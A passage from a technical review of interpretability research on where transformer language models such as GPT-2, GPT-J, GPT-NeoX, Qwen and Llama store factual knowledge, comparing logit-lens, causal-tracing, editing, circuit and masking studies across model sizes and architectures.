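| 7 | 17.0 | 24.6 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| 9 | 29.5 | 34.9 |
| 10 | 34.4 | 37.3 |
| 11 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

With either lens, accuracy rises fastest in layers 7 to 9, at relative depths of 0.64 to 0.82, so the late gain is not just a side effect of the output format. But accuracy is measured on ordinary tokens, many of which can be predicted without knowing a fact about the world, and the gain at each layer combines the effects of its attention and MLP sublayers.

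The layer at which the answer emerges varies a lot across Balogh's individual examples. "Lincoln" ranks first after "Abraham" from layer 0 on. In a prompt about the 1969 landing, "moon" overtakes "planet" at the MLP of layer 10, and in a prompt about the speed of light, "second" ranks first only at layer 11.

### Does the last MLP layer retrieve facts?

Balogh's main argument is that the MLP of layer 11 mostly adjusts answers already in the residual stream. He calls this routing, rather than retrieval, and attributes it to 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons. Five of them tend to fire together and push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and". Ten others suppress wrong candidates, and five respond to boundaries such as the start of a paragraph. The remaining seven, which he calls consensus neurons, are active on most ordinary text.

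The number of active consensus neurons predicts whether the layer helps. On average, the layer raised the correct token's probability by 0.187 when none of the seven neurons was active, and lowered it by 0.020 when all seven were active, which happened on 38 percent of tokens. The layer therefore seems most useful where the context is unusual.

Balogh tested for stored facts with 160 prompts in 15 categories, including capitals, physics and music. He set aside the routing neurons and added up the outputs of the others, starting with the largest, to see whether the sum alone pointed to the right answer. The right answer ranked among the top ten tokens for 18 prompts (11 percent) when he accounted for how strongly each neuron fired, and for none when he did not.

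The 11 percent success rate is for all 160 prompts, although the paper also describes it as the rate for highly constrained completions. The clearest successes were constrained phrases. "Second" ranked first after "300,000 km per", and "C" ranked first after "100 degrees". None of the 15 capitals reached the top ten, and "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for the capital of France.

This is reasonable evidence that layer 11 can't supply most of these facts by itself, but the layer may still contribute to them. If a fact is divided among eight layers, the part in layer 11 could raise "Paris" relative to "Rome" and still leave thousands of unrelated tokens above both. Even the unmodified GPT-2 Small does poorly on some of the prompts. It appears to have ranked "Paris" fifth, for example, so a poor result for one of its layers is unsurprising.

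Balogh also looked for knowledge neurons in layer 11, using the gradient method on 20 factual prompts. Of the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt, 7.3 on average belonged to his routing group, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the routing neurons were among the highest-ranked for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Neurons that store particular facts should differ between a prompt about Paris and one about Jupiter, as they largely did in BERT.

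Niu and colleagues' work on grammar gives this some independent support. Four of the layer 11 neurons they list for GPT-2 (1611, 2044, 2173 and 2910) also belong to Balogh's routing group, and all four are among the eight that recurred across his factual prompts. These neurons therefore influence the model's predictions of pronouns, verbs and facts, as one would expect of neurons that adjust predictions in general.

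When Balogh set the 20 neurons for a prompt to zero, the right answer's probability rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Balogh takes this as the opposite of what would happen if the neurons stored the fact. The result is also odd because each score comes from ablating one neuron, so removing highly scored neurons should lower the probability. Perhaps removing twenty at once has a different effect from removing each separately. Or perhaps the neurons were ranked by the size of their scores regardless of sign, which would also select neurons that lower the answer's probability. In that case the experiment would be poor evidence about the kind of neurons that Dai and colleagues selected, which had high positive scores.

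He concludes that the facts reach layer 11 through attention. His direct evidence is that removing attention heads lowered the right answer's probability by 1.4 points. But the last MLP's input also contains the outputs of the eleven MLP layers below it, and attention may only have moved what they retrieved. Even if he is right about layer 11, the facts could be stored in any of those layers.

Balogh compared all twelve layers, but he looked for groups of neurons that fire together, not for facts, so his comparison can't show where facts are held. For each pair of neurons, he took the tokens on which at least one fired and computed the share on which both did. The highest share was 0.998 in layer 11 and 0.384 in layer 10, and it was lower in earlier layers. He infers that only the last layer has a readable routing mechanism. But an automatic search of layer 11 found a maximum of only 0.123,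 so it missed the group he already knew about. If he used the same search on the other layers, as the table of results suggests, it could have missed similar groups there.

### Evidence for layer 0

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, looked for facts in the weights of GPT-2 Small directly. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top$$

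Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming vector and adds one direction to the output. A training procedure then searches for a split that reproduces the model's output on chosen sentences with as few pieces as possible.

The decomposition used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", both of which GPT-2 Small completes correctly. It needed 96 active pieces. In the MLP of layer 0, two of these were active only at the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one only at "Woods".

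Christensen and Smith then suppressed these directions in the original model, which markedly lowered the probability of the right sport. For Bryant, the drop was largest when they suppressed one direction at each of the two tokens. Suppression had little effect on the other athlete or on a set of 100 generated factual sentences. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. Christensen and Smith conclude that some facts originate as early as the first MLP layer.

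The intervention is selective, but it doesn't show what the pieces do. They could link Bryant to basketball, or they could help the model recognise the name "Kobe Bryant", which a later layer then links to basketball. In both cases, suppressing them would lower the probability of "basketball" and leave predictions about Tiger Woods unaffected. The reversed question doesn't distinguish the two either, because it doesn't require the model to recognise the name in the prompt. A better test would be whether the model can still give Bryant's team and nationality after the suppression. If it can't, the pieces probably encode his identity.

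The same paper contains the nearest thing to a layer-by-layer ablation of MLPs in GPT-2 Small. Christensen and Smith set each MLP layer to zero in turn and measured the probability of "basketball" on the Bryant prompt. The probability fell to zero when they removed layer 0, but they don't treat this as evidence that the fact is stored there, because removing that layer damages the model generally. The model still answered correctly without the layer where an edit would be most effective. They regard this as conclusive proof that the fact is not in that layer, but that goes too far, because the model would also still answer correctly if another layer held a copy of the fact.

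They also ran causal tracing on both prompts, and restoring MLP outputs anywhere from layer 0 to layer 5 helped. A single MLP at layer 1 would be enough to produce this whole range, because the tracing used the ten-layer window of Meng and colleagues. Both traces still point to the lower half of the model, which Dai's BERT result would not suggest.

### Early recall of idioms and facts

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) provide more systematic evidence in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*. They tested the next two sizes of GPT-2, Medium and Large, and two sizes of BERT, but not GPT-2 Small. They chose idioms because the last word is hard to guess from grammar or general meaning. Someone who has never met "make a mountain out of a molehill" would be unlikely to supply "molehill". Of 814 idioms, GPT-2 Medium completed 364 and GPT-2 Large completed 392.

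Haviv and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the last word of each idiom through the layers and found two phases. First, the word's rank among the model's predictions rose from the thousands almost to the top, while its probability stayed near zero. Then its probability rose sharply, to above 0.6 on average by the last layer. In GPT-2 Large, the first phase lasted until about layer 19 of 36. They infer that the model retrieves memorised phrases in its early layers, and that the upper layers only increase its confidence.

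They checked this on 100 idioms in GPT-2 Medium by removing all but the ten most influential neurons from up to three neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Removing these neurons from layer 0 changed every answer. The share of changed answers fell steeply over the first ten layers, and interventions in the upper layers rarely changed the answer. This is stronger evidence than the lens alone, though some of the effect in early layers may come from disrupting general processing.

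The pattern for facts was similar but appeared in later layers. Haviv and colleagues used 17,855 factual statements, excluding easily guessed ones, and GPT-2 Medium completed only 786 of them, or 4.4 percent. For these, the answer came close to first place at layer 15 (layer 16 in their numbering, which starts at 1). That is a relative depth of 0.65, so the answer didn't rank near the top until the upper half of the model, though it may have been present earlier in a form that the logit lens couldn't detect.

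The average probability of the right answer then fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. Haviv and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, most of which have several acceptable continuations. In 82 of the 100 they examined, the model's top five tokens included more than one correct continuation. The drop also resembles Balogh's finding that the last MLP of GPT-2 Small often lowers the probability of a token the model already favours. In both models, the last layers seem to redistribute probability among tokens that earlier layers made likely.

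### Why the studies disagree

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, survey this literature and find that different studies place memory in the lower, middle or final layers. They point out that the studies also differ in method, kind of memory and model size. For example, one group edited facts in a 6-layer transformer and mostly changed its bottom layer, Dai and colleagues used a 12-layer BERT, and Meng and colleagues mainly used the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Comparing these results by depth would therefore give a misleading picture of the effect of scale.

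Even among models with twelve layers, the answers differ. Dankers and Titov cite a study of GPT-Neo-125M, a next-token model about the size of GPT-2 Small, which found that the lower layers mattered most for reciting memorised passages of 50 tokens. Dai's knowledge neurons were in the upper layers, so the number of layers can't explain the disagreement.

Dankers and Titov tested four 12-layer models, including BERT-base and GPT-Neo-125M. They mislabelled 15 percent of the training examples in each of 12 classification tasks, trained the models until they had memorised the wrong labels, and then replaced or retrained layers to find where those labels were stored. Changing any single layer usually undid less than 15 percent of the memorisation. In the two tasks they describe in detail for OPT-125m, undoing it fully required changing seven to ten layers.

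These results show that a memory can be widely spread in a model with only twelve layers, so a fact in a small model may be no more concentrated than one in a large model. They don't show where GPT-2 Small stores facts, because a wrong label that a model learns in fine-tuning is a different kind of memory from a fact it learns in pretraining.

In a preliminary test, Dankers and Titov let only two known layers learn the wrong labels, then checked whether each method found those layers. Methods that replace or retrain layers almost always succeeded, but a gradient method ranked a correct layer first only slightly more than 60 percent of the time. Dai and colleagues used a different gradient method, but this result is another reason to be cautious about layer distributions based on gradients alone.

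### What the late-layer result can support

The late-layer result is well supported as a claim about where predictions become readable. In GPT-2 Small, both lenses show correct predictions becoming readable mostly from layer 7 on. The MLP layers contribute to this, as when "moon" overtakes "planet" at layer 10.

It is much weaker as a claim about storage. The BERT study looked only at the position where the model predicts the answer, and Balogh's tests suggest that the last MLP of GPT-2 Small can't produce most facts on its own. The evidence for early layers is more direct but covers only two athletes, so it doesn't establish that GPT-2 Small generally stores facts in layer 0. Layers 1 to 10 haven't been ruled out. Work on newer models also gives little reason to expect a single location. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports several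 alternative paths for the same fact, each with several necessary steps, and *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that blocking early MLP layers substantially impairs recall in GPT and Llama models.

The two causal traces of GPT-2 Small give no sign that facts are stored at a different relative depth in GPT-2 XL. They cover relative depths of 0 to 0.45, and the same kind of measurement in GPT-2 XL puts the MLP peak at layer 17, a relative depth of 0.36. Facts seem to move from a relative depth of about 0.9 to 0.36 if one instead takes layers 9 to 11 as their location in GPT-2 Small, but the 0.9 figure mostly reflects readout, while the 0.36 figure reflects recall at the subject.

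## Does the location move as models grow from GPT-2 Medium to 20 billion parameters and beyond?

The most direct evidence comes from causal traces that Meng and colleagues ran on five models, ranging from GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) to GPT-NeoX (44 layers, 20 billion parameters). All five show the same broad pattern. But Meng and colleagues give exact peak layers only for GPT-2 XL, so their comparison can't show whether the peak stays at the same relative depth.

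### The peaks in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue sentences built from their dataset of facts, and kept 1,000 prompts for which the model generated the correct answer before any other capitalised word. They ran each prompt with ten different samples of noise, which lowered the correct token's average probability from 27.0 to 8.47 percent.

The table shows how far restoration brought that probability back up. The fifth column gives the average over all prompts when every prompt is restored at the same layer and type of token. The last column gives the average when each prompt is restored at the location that works best for it.

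| Restored | Token | Peak layer | Relative depth | Probability at the peak (%) | Probability at each prompt's best location (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One residual stream vector | Last subject token | 15 | 0.32 | 17.2 | 19.5 |
| MLP outputs of ten layers | Last subject token | 17 | 0.36 | 15.0 | 23.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the prompt | 32 | 0.68 | 16.5 | 19.4 |

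(The 17.2 comes from adding the indirect effect of 8.7 points in the main text to the corrupted baseline. The appendix gives 15.0 instead, and the two can't both be right.)

The MLP window centred on layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, or 0.28 to 0.47 in relative depth. The attention window centred on layer 32 covers layers 28 to 37, or 0.60 to 0.79. These ranges don't overlap, so the separation between recall at the subject and the later transfer to the last token doesn't depend on the exact centre of either window. The centres are slightly uncertain, since elsewhere in the same paper the researchers centre the MLP effect on layer 18 and the attention effect on layer 33.

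The last two columns differ most for MLP outputs. Restoring the best run of ten MLP layers for each prompt recovers about 82 percent of the damage on average, while restoring the run centred on layer 17 for every prompt recovers only about 35 percent. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Part of it probably reflects real differences between facts. If one fact depends mostly on layers 10 to 19 and another on layers 20 to 29, their average trace will be broad even though each fact's own trace is narrow.

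The most important token also varies. For "Windows Media Player", restoring MLP outputs at "Windows", but not at the last words, recovers the manufacturer. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the important word is "Mitsubishi". Averaging effects at the last subject token makes such facts look weakly localised, even if they are well localised at another token.

If the average trace is broader in a larger model, each fact may be spread over more layers, or different facts may be stored in layers that are further apart. Only traces of individual facts can distinguish these explanations, and published comparisons across model sizes report averages.

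### The same traces in four other models

Meng and colleagues also traced GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, and two EleutherAI models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. For the EleutherAI models, they reused the GPT-2 XL prompts, leaving out those that the larger model would have answered differently, and adjusted the noise to the size of each model's embeddings. In all four models, restoring MLP outputs had a strong effect at the last subject token. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, as in GPT-2 XL, attention dominated at the last token of the prompt.

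They report that the layers with the strongest effects differ from one model to another, but not which layers these are. This rules out a fixed layer number, but the relative depth could still be constant or vary considerably. For example, an MLP peak at a constant relative depth of 0.36 would be at about layer 8 in GPT-2 Medium, layer 13 in GPT-2 Large, layer 10 in GPT-J and layer 16 in GPT-NeoX.

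Even exact peaks would need some care, because the ten-layer window covers a larger share of a shallower model.

The researchers report that attention in the first few layers at the last subject token matters more in the larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, than in GPT-2. They suggest that attention weights may store more of the facts in these models, or that models with fewer layers than GPT-2 XL may have to combine the words of a name in just one or two layers, while GPT-2 XL can use more.

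The second explanation seems weak for GPT-NeoX, which has only four fewer layers than GPT-2 XL. It also predicts strong early attention in GPT-2 Medium, which has fewer layers than either EleutherAI model, but none is reported there.

Attention sublayers with strong effects also reportedly appear earlier in the stack in GPT-NeoX than in the smaller GPT-2 models. If these are the sublayers that transfer information to the last token, a change in how the model completes the prompts could explain the shift, even if facts are stored in the same layers.

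In an informal replication of causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, the layers at which information passed from the corrupted word to the last token varied across three kinds of prompt. Across about 40 prompts, these were roughly layers 7 to 13 for strings that the model can recite, such as ".co.uk" or the digits of pi, layers 15 to 22 for familiar English phrases, and layers 25 to 35 for factual statements. The location thus moved from a relative depth of about 0.2 to about 0.6 within a single model. The prompts also differed in length and difficulty, so their kind may not be the only cause.

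A larger model has probably memorised more sentences word for word. If GPT-NeoX reproduces from memory some of the statements that GPT-2 XL has to infer from the subject, GPT-NeoX's average trace would shift towards earlier layers, even when both models are given the same prompts.

### Edits at different sizes

Editing experiments are another possible source of layer numbers, because researchers must choose which layer to edit in each model. Meng and colleagues applied ROME, which changes one MLP layer, to four of the models. In the table, the paraphrase score is the share of reworded prompts on which the edited model prefers the new answer to the old one. The neighbour score is the share of prompts about related subjects on which the edited model still prefers the true answer.

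| Model | Edited layer | Relative depth | Paraphrase score (%) | Neighbour score (%) | Neighbour score before editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Not stated | – | 96.4 | 71.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | Not stated | – | 96.3 | 73.4 | 75.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 18 | 0.38 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| GPT-J | 5 | 0.19 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 83.0 |

The edit layer for GPT-J has half the relative depth of the one for GPT-2 XL. This is only weak evidence that the location moves towards the start of the model, because GPT-J's layer 5 is a default setting and edits to GPT-J succeeded at almost every layer that Hase and colleagues tried.

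The scores hardly change with model size. Changing one MLP layer is enough to override a fact in both a 24-layer model and a 48-layer model. These results show no sign that edits get harder in deeper models, as one might expect if those models divided each fact among more layers. But an edit can override a fact without showing where it is stored, so the original facts could still be more spread out in the larger models.

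### Recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

In the 2023 study of recall described earlier, Geva and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL with GPT-J on about 1,200 queries each. To measure how much information about the subject is in the vector at the last subject token, they translated the vector at each layer into vocabulary entries, took the top 50, and calculated the share that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. This share, which they call the attributes rate, rises through the layers in both models and comes close to 50 percent.

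In GPT-2 XL, cancelling the MLP outputs of ten successive early layers caused the drop of about 88 percent described earlier, and GPT-J showed a similar trend. Early MLP layers therefore seem to build up the subject's vector in both models. The experiment can only locate this process to within ten layers, which is over a third of GPT-J.

Before any layer has run, the most informative token embedding of a subject has an average attributes rate of 19.3 percent in GPT-2 XL and 28.6 percent in GPT-J. GPT-J's embeddings already contain more of the information in a form that the output matrix can decode, so its layers have less to add by this measure.

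A second experiment by Geva and colleagues gives a fairer comparison because it intervenes on nearly the same share of each model's layers. They prevented the last token from attending to the subject in a run of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL (19 percent of its depth) and five in GPT-J (18 percent). In both models, blocking this attention in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which contains the question, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent and did so at earlier layers.

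The steps therefore occur in the same order in a 48-layer and a 28-layer model. The last token first takes in the question and then the information about the subject. The description of the second step's depth is the same for both models, but it is too vague to rule out a shift of several layers.

When attention extracted the answer, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer in 39.3 percent of cases in GPT-J and 30.2 percent in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 23 to 44.

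This agrees with Meng and colleagues' suspicion that attention stores more in the larger models, though the two results concern different heads. The links Geva and colleagues found are mostly in upper layers, while the stronger attention effect in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX is in the bottom layers. If attention does take over some storage, studies that measure only MLP layers will miss part of any change in location.

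### Circuits in GPT-2 Medium and Large

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for all the components that work together to produce a fact. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. An edge between two nodes means that the later one receives the output of the earlier one. For each edge $e$, they remove that contribution and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer $o$ falls for subject $s$ and relation $r$:

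$$S(e) = \log \mathcal{G}(o \mid s, r) - \log \mathcal{G}_{/e}(o \mid s, r)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the model's graph and $\mathcal{G}_{/e}$ is the same graph without edge $e$. If the drop is below a threshold, the edge stays out and the search moves on to the next one. The edges that remain form the circuit.

In GPT-2 Medium, circuits with less than 10 percent of the model's computation graph kept most of its performance. The circuits covered 14 kinds of knowledge, four of them factual, and were built using facts that the model mostly knew. The full model ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens for 98 percent of these facts, and the circuits did so for 73 percent.

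On held-out facts, the averages were 44 and 47 percent, while random circuits of the same size scored zero. But on held-out facts about capital cities, both the full model and the circuit scored zero, so that test provides no evidence about how the model recalls capitals.

Yao and colleagues describe knowledge in GPT-2 Medium and Large as spread across attention heads and MLPs in several layers. Their circuits in GPT-2 Medium used more components from the lower layers than from the upper ones.

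Their worked example, in GPT-2 Medium, is "The official language of France is French". At the last token, the answer's rank improves gradually through the early and middle layers and reaches first place after the MLP of layer 17, at a relative depth of 0.74. That MLP receives input from several attention heads in layers 14 and 15. One of these heads responds to the word "language", and another attends to "France" and has an output that already contains the answer. The layer 17 MLP thus seems to combine and strengthen information that reached the last token earlier, so 0.74 would be the depth at which the model reads out the fact, not where it stores it.

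In TinyLlama, a small model with the Llama design, the important components were concentrated in fewer layers, and the answer's rank improved sharply around them. The researchers suggest this reflects how much knowledge each model can hold, but they haven't tested the idea. They report no difference in spread between GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, the two models in the study that differ mainly in size.

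Suppose two edges each carry a full copy of the same information. Removing the first has no effect, so the search discards it. Removing the second would then have a large effect, because it is the only copy left, so the search keeps it. The finished circuit therefore contains only one copy, and the order of the search determines which one. A circuit that covers several layers is evidence that a fact needs contributions from several places, but it can't show how many spare copies the full model has.

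### Masks in all four sizes of GPT-2

Bayazit and colleagues are the only researchers discussed here who applied one method to all four sizes of GPT-2, including GPT-2 Small. They trained a mask to find a small set of weights whose removal suppresses chosen facts. For the three larger models, they used three groups of simple category statements, such as "A chart is a map". They measured success by the rise in perplexity.

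Removing the selected weights raised the perplexity of these statements by an average of 256 in GPT-2 Medium, 5,780 in GPT-2 Large and 536 in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 Small, the average increase over seven groups was 591. Effects on unrelated statements and ordinary text were small. The increases show no steady trend with model size, and the GPT-2 Large result is weak evidence because a few extreme values can dominate an average perplexity.

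The study can't show whether larger models store facts in different layers, because the masks covered only the upper half of the layers. Bayazit and colleagues left out the lower half because, they argue, the first layers process basic features of language, which the model may need before it can use any knowledge. They report that a comparison of different layer choices supports this decision.

But causal tracing finds recall at the subject in the lower half of the model. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP window with the strongest effect ends at layer 22, and the upper half starts at layer 24. In GPT-2 Small, the masks covered layers 6 to 11, while the two traces described in the previous section point to layers 0 to 5.

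The weights that the search found necessary for these statements are all above the layers that tracing identifies. The two results needn't conflict, because these weights may help extract or read out the answer instead of storing it. In GPT-2 Small, the selected weights were denser in attention sublayers than in MLP layers, which fits this interpretation.

They were also denser in layers 6 and 11, the first and last layers searched. Because the density was high at layer 6, it may well be high in the layers below too, but those layers would have to be searched to find out.

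When the researchers repeated the mask search in GPT-2 Small for the same statements with a different random start, the two sets of weights had only 3 to 4 percent in common. Removing three such sets together raised the perplexity by 1,984, compared with 379 for one set, though it also did more damage to unrelated statements. If each fact depended on a single small group of weights, the searches should have found the same group every time, so there seem to be many different ways to disrupt a fact even in this 12-layer model.

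### From 355 million to 176 billion parameters

Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, cover the widest range of sizes. Their method searches the weights directly, without running the model on any text. It treats each key or value in an MLP layer as a vector in the same space as the word embeddings. To find knowledge about company heads, they take the embedding $e$ of "CEO" and select the $k$ keys $p$, from all $L$ layers, with the highest cosine similarity $s$ to it:

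$$Q(e) = \mathrm{top}_k \left\{ s(e, p) \;\middle|\; p \in \bigcup_{l=0}^{L-1} \mathrm{rows}\left(W_{in}^{(l)}\right) \right\}$$

They then set the selected keys to zero and ask the model to name the heads of 500 large companies. For comparison, they remove the same number of random keys. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the two, in percentage points, when they remove 0.1 or 2 percent of the keys. A larger gap means that the search found keys that matter more for this task. (OPT is a family of models from Meta, and Bloom comes from the BigScience research project.)

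| Model | Parameters | Gap at 0.1% removed | Gap at 2% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 21.0 | 41.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 68.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7 billion | 28.8 | 79.4 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 50.9 | 62.3 |
| OPT-66B | 66 billion | 24.0 | 66.7 |
| Bloom | 176 billion | 46.1 | 72.3 |

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues see no correlation between model size and how well the method works, though they note that targeted removal affects Bloom most and GPT-2 Medium least. In the table, however, the rank correlation between size and gap across the six models is 0.66 at 0.1 percent and 0.37 at 2 percent. With only six models, neither correlation differs reliably from zero, but there could still be a moderate relationship.

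The three OPT models are a better comparison because they share a design. Among them, the gap grows from the 1.3-billion-parameter model to the 6.7-billion-parameter model, then shrinks in the largest. The large gap for GPT-NeoX may partly reflect general damage to the model. At 2 percent, targeted removal also lowered GPT-NeoX's accuracy on a control task about national capitals to 71 percent, compared with 96 percent after random removal.

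The gap measures how well a search can find relevant weights, not which layers they are in. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also describe the layers from which the search selected its keys and values. In the OPT models, the number of selected keys peaks in the first third of the model and again in the last layer, while the values are most common at both ends. In GPT-NeoX, the keys are concentrated in the first layers and the values in the last ones. These patterns differ more between model families than between sizes of OPT.

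But they can't show where facts are stored. The method can only find weights that resemble word embeddings, and such weights are more likely to be in the layers closest to the input and output. And because the search word is "CEO", the method probably finds weights that deal with the topic in general rather than those that link one company to one person.

The same researchers report one result that does suggest greater spread in a larger model. They searched OPT models for weights related to toxic language and removed about 1 percent of the MLP values. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11 to 15 in OPT-1.3B and from 9 to 64 in OPT-6.7B. They suggest that the larger model may represent broad concepts less sparsely, or that their way of defining the concept doesn't work at that scale. Toxicity is a tendency in what a model writes, not a fact, so even if the first explanation is correct,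 it might not apply to facts.

### Peak layers by model

The table lists the layers these studies report. "Not stated" means that the researchers made the measurement but give no layer number. The spread column gives the layers inside the window at the peak, or the researchers' own description. The tracing and circuit entries aren't directly comparable, because most of the tracing entries concern recall at the subject and the circuit entry concerns readout.

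| Model (layers) | Measurement | Peak layer | Relative depth | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12) | MLP tracing, many facts | No published trace found | – | – |
| GPT-2 Small (12) | MLP tracing, two prompts (Christensen and Smith) | 0 to 5 | 0 to 0.45 | Ten-layer window, so the true range may be one layer |
| GPT-2 Medium (24) | MLP tracing (Meng and colleagues) | Not stated | – | Not stated |
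| GPT-2 Medium (24) | Circuit for one fact, readout (Yao and colleagues) | 17 | 0.74 | Several layers |
| GPT-2 Large (36) | MLP tracing (Meng and colleagues) | Not stated | – | Not stated |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | Residual stream tracing (Meng and colleagues) | 15 | 0.32 | Not stated |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | MLP tracing (Meng and colleagues) | 17 | 0.36 | Layers 13 to 22 |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | Attention tracing, last token (Meng and colleagues) | 32 | 0.68 | Layers 28 to 37 |
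| GPT-2 XL (48) | Cancelling MLP outputs (Geva and colleagues) | Early layers, no number | – | Ten layers at a time |
| GPT-J (28) | MLP tracing (Meng and colleagues) | Not stated | – | Not stated |
| GPT-J (28) | Cancelling MLP outputs (Geva and colleagues) | Similar to GPT-2 XL, no number | – | Ten layers at a time |
| GPT-NeoX (44) | MLP tracing (Meng and colleagues) | Not stated | – | Not stated |

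## Is the difference due to size, or to architecture and training?

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J differ in much more than size. Each difference in the table could move a measured peak even if size had no effect.

| What differs | Example | How it could move the measured location |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 48 layers in GPT-2 XL, 28 in GPT-J | A ten-layer window covers more of the shallower model |
| Width | 768 in GPT-2 Small, 1,600 in GPT-2 XL | A wider layer has more key-value pairs, so fewer layers could hold the same facts |
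| Block design | GPT-J runs attention and MLP in parallel | An MLP that needs new attention output has to wait until the next layer |
| Training data | OpenAI and EleutherAI used different text | A model that has memorised a sentence may complete it by another route |
| Known facts | GPT-2 Medium completed only 4.4 percent of the statements that Haviv and colleagues tried | Averages cover different facts in different models |

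The average depth can differ between models because the larger one knows more facts, even if the facts they share peak at the same depth in both. Suppose, for illustration, that a small model knows 100 common facts and a large one knows those 100 plus 500 rarer ones. If the common facts peak at a relative depth of 0.30 in both models and the rarer ones at 0.50, the average is 0.30 in the small model and 0.47 in the large one. Tracing only the shared facts avoids this problem, but the result then applies only to facts common enough for the small model to know.

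A fair test of size would therefore compare models from one family, with the same design and training text. It would trace facts that every model gets right and scale the window to each model's depth. EleutherAI's Pythia models would suit this test, since every size was trained on the same text in the same order. Width and depth usually grow together even within a family, but the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5 both have 28 layers, so depth can't explain a difference between them.

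### Seventeen models and one method

The closest study to such a test is *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (EMNLP 2025), which covers five GPT models, three Llama models, five Qwen-2.5 models and four models that DeepSeek built on Qwen and Llama. One of the GPT models is GPT-2 Small, which the study traces over many facts, so the "no published trace found" entry in the previous table is wrong.

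The researchers used 100 prompts with correct predictions, but don't say whether the prompts were the same for every model. They intervened at the last token of the subject in three ways.

1. Restoration is causal tracing as described earlier, applied to the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs.
2. Severing restores the stream but keeps the attention or MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The measure is how much of the indirect effect disappears.
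3. Knockout uses no noise. It sets the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and measures how many related words remain, using a version of Geva and colleagues' attributes rate that also accepts words of similar meaning.

In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP layers had the strongest effects, and knocking those layers out caused a large drop in related words. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had unusually large effects, and knocking out early attention also caused a large drop. The researchers conclude that Qwen-type models store facts more in early attention than in MLP layers.

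Severing points the other way. The table shows how much of the effect disappeared when they severed the layers where it was most concentrated.

| Model | Attention severed (%) | MLP severed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1 | 83.6 |

By this test, the MLP layers matter far more than attention in all four models, and attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. The researchers trust the knockouts more, because they argue that severing understates the importance of attention when information can reach the token by other routes.

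Both results would make sense if early attention in Qwen supplied something that recall in the MLP layers depends on. Restoring clean attention outputs would then help, because later MLP layers could process them. Severing attention would have little effect, because the restored stream already contains what attention had supplied. Attention could therefore be necessary for recall without storing the facts.

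Attention might supply the rest of a name, since "Needle" alone doesn't identify the Space Needle. The researchers tested this with 100 prompts whose subjects are a single token, reworded so that all the models they compared gave the same predictions. The strong early attention effect in Qwen remained, so joining the parts of a name can't be the whole explanation. The evidence supports a larger role for early attention in Qwen's recall, but it doesn't prove that facts are stored there.

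### What separates Qwen from GPT and Llama?

The researchers compared several design features and found none that accounts for the split.

- The size of the MLP layer doesn't. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 key-value pairs per layer and relies on early MLP layers, while Qwen-2.5-14B has nearly as many (13,824) and relies on early attention.
- The total number of attention heads doesn't either. Qwen models with 336 and 1,920 heads show the attention pattern, and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024, doesn't.
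- Llama and Qwen share a variant of attention in which several heads use the same keys and values, so this can't explain why they differ.
- Their vocabularies are also of similar size, at about 128,000 and 152,000 entries.

The effect of training data was not tested, but the DeepSeek models give some indirect evidence about training. Their recall patterns mostly match those of the models DeepSeek started from: the ones built on Qwen show strong early attention effects, and the one built on Llama doesn't. The difference therefore probably comes from the architecture or the original training rather than from DeepSeek's further training.

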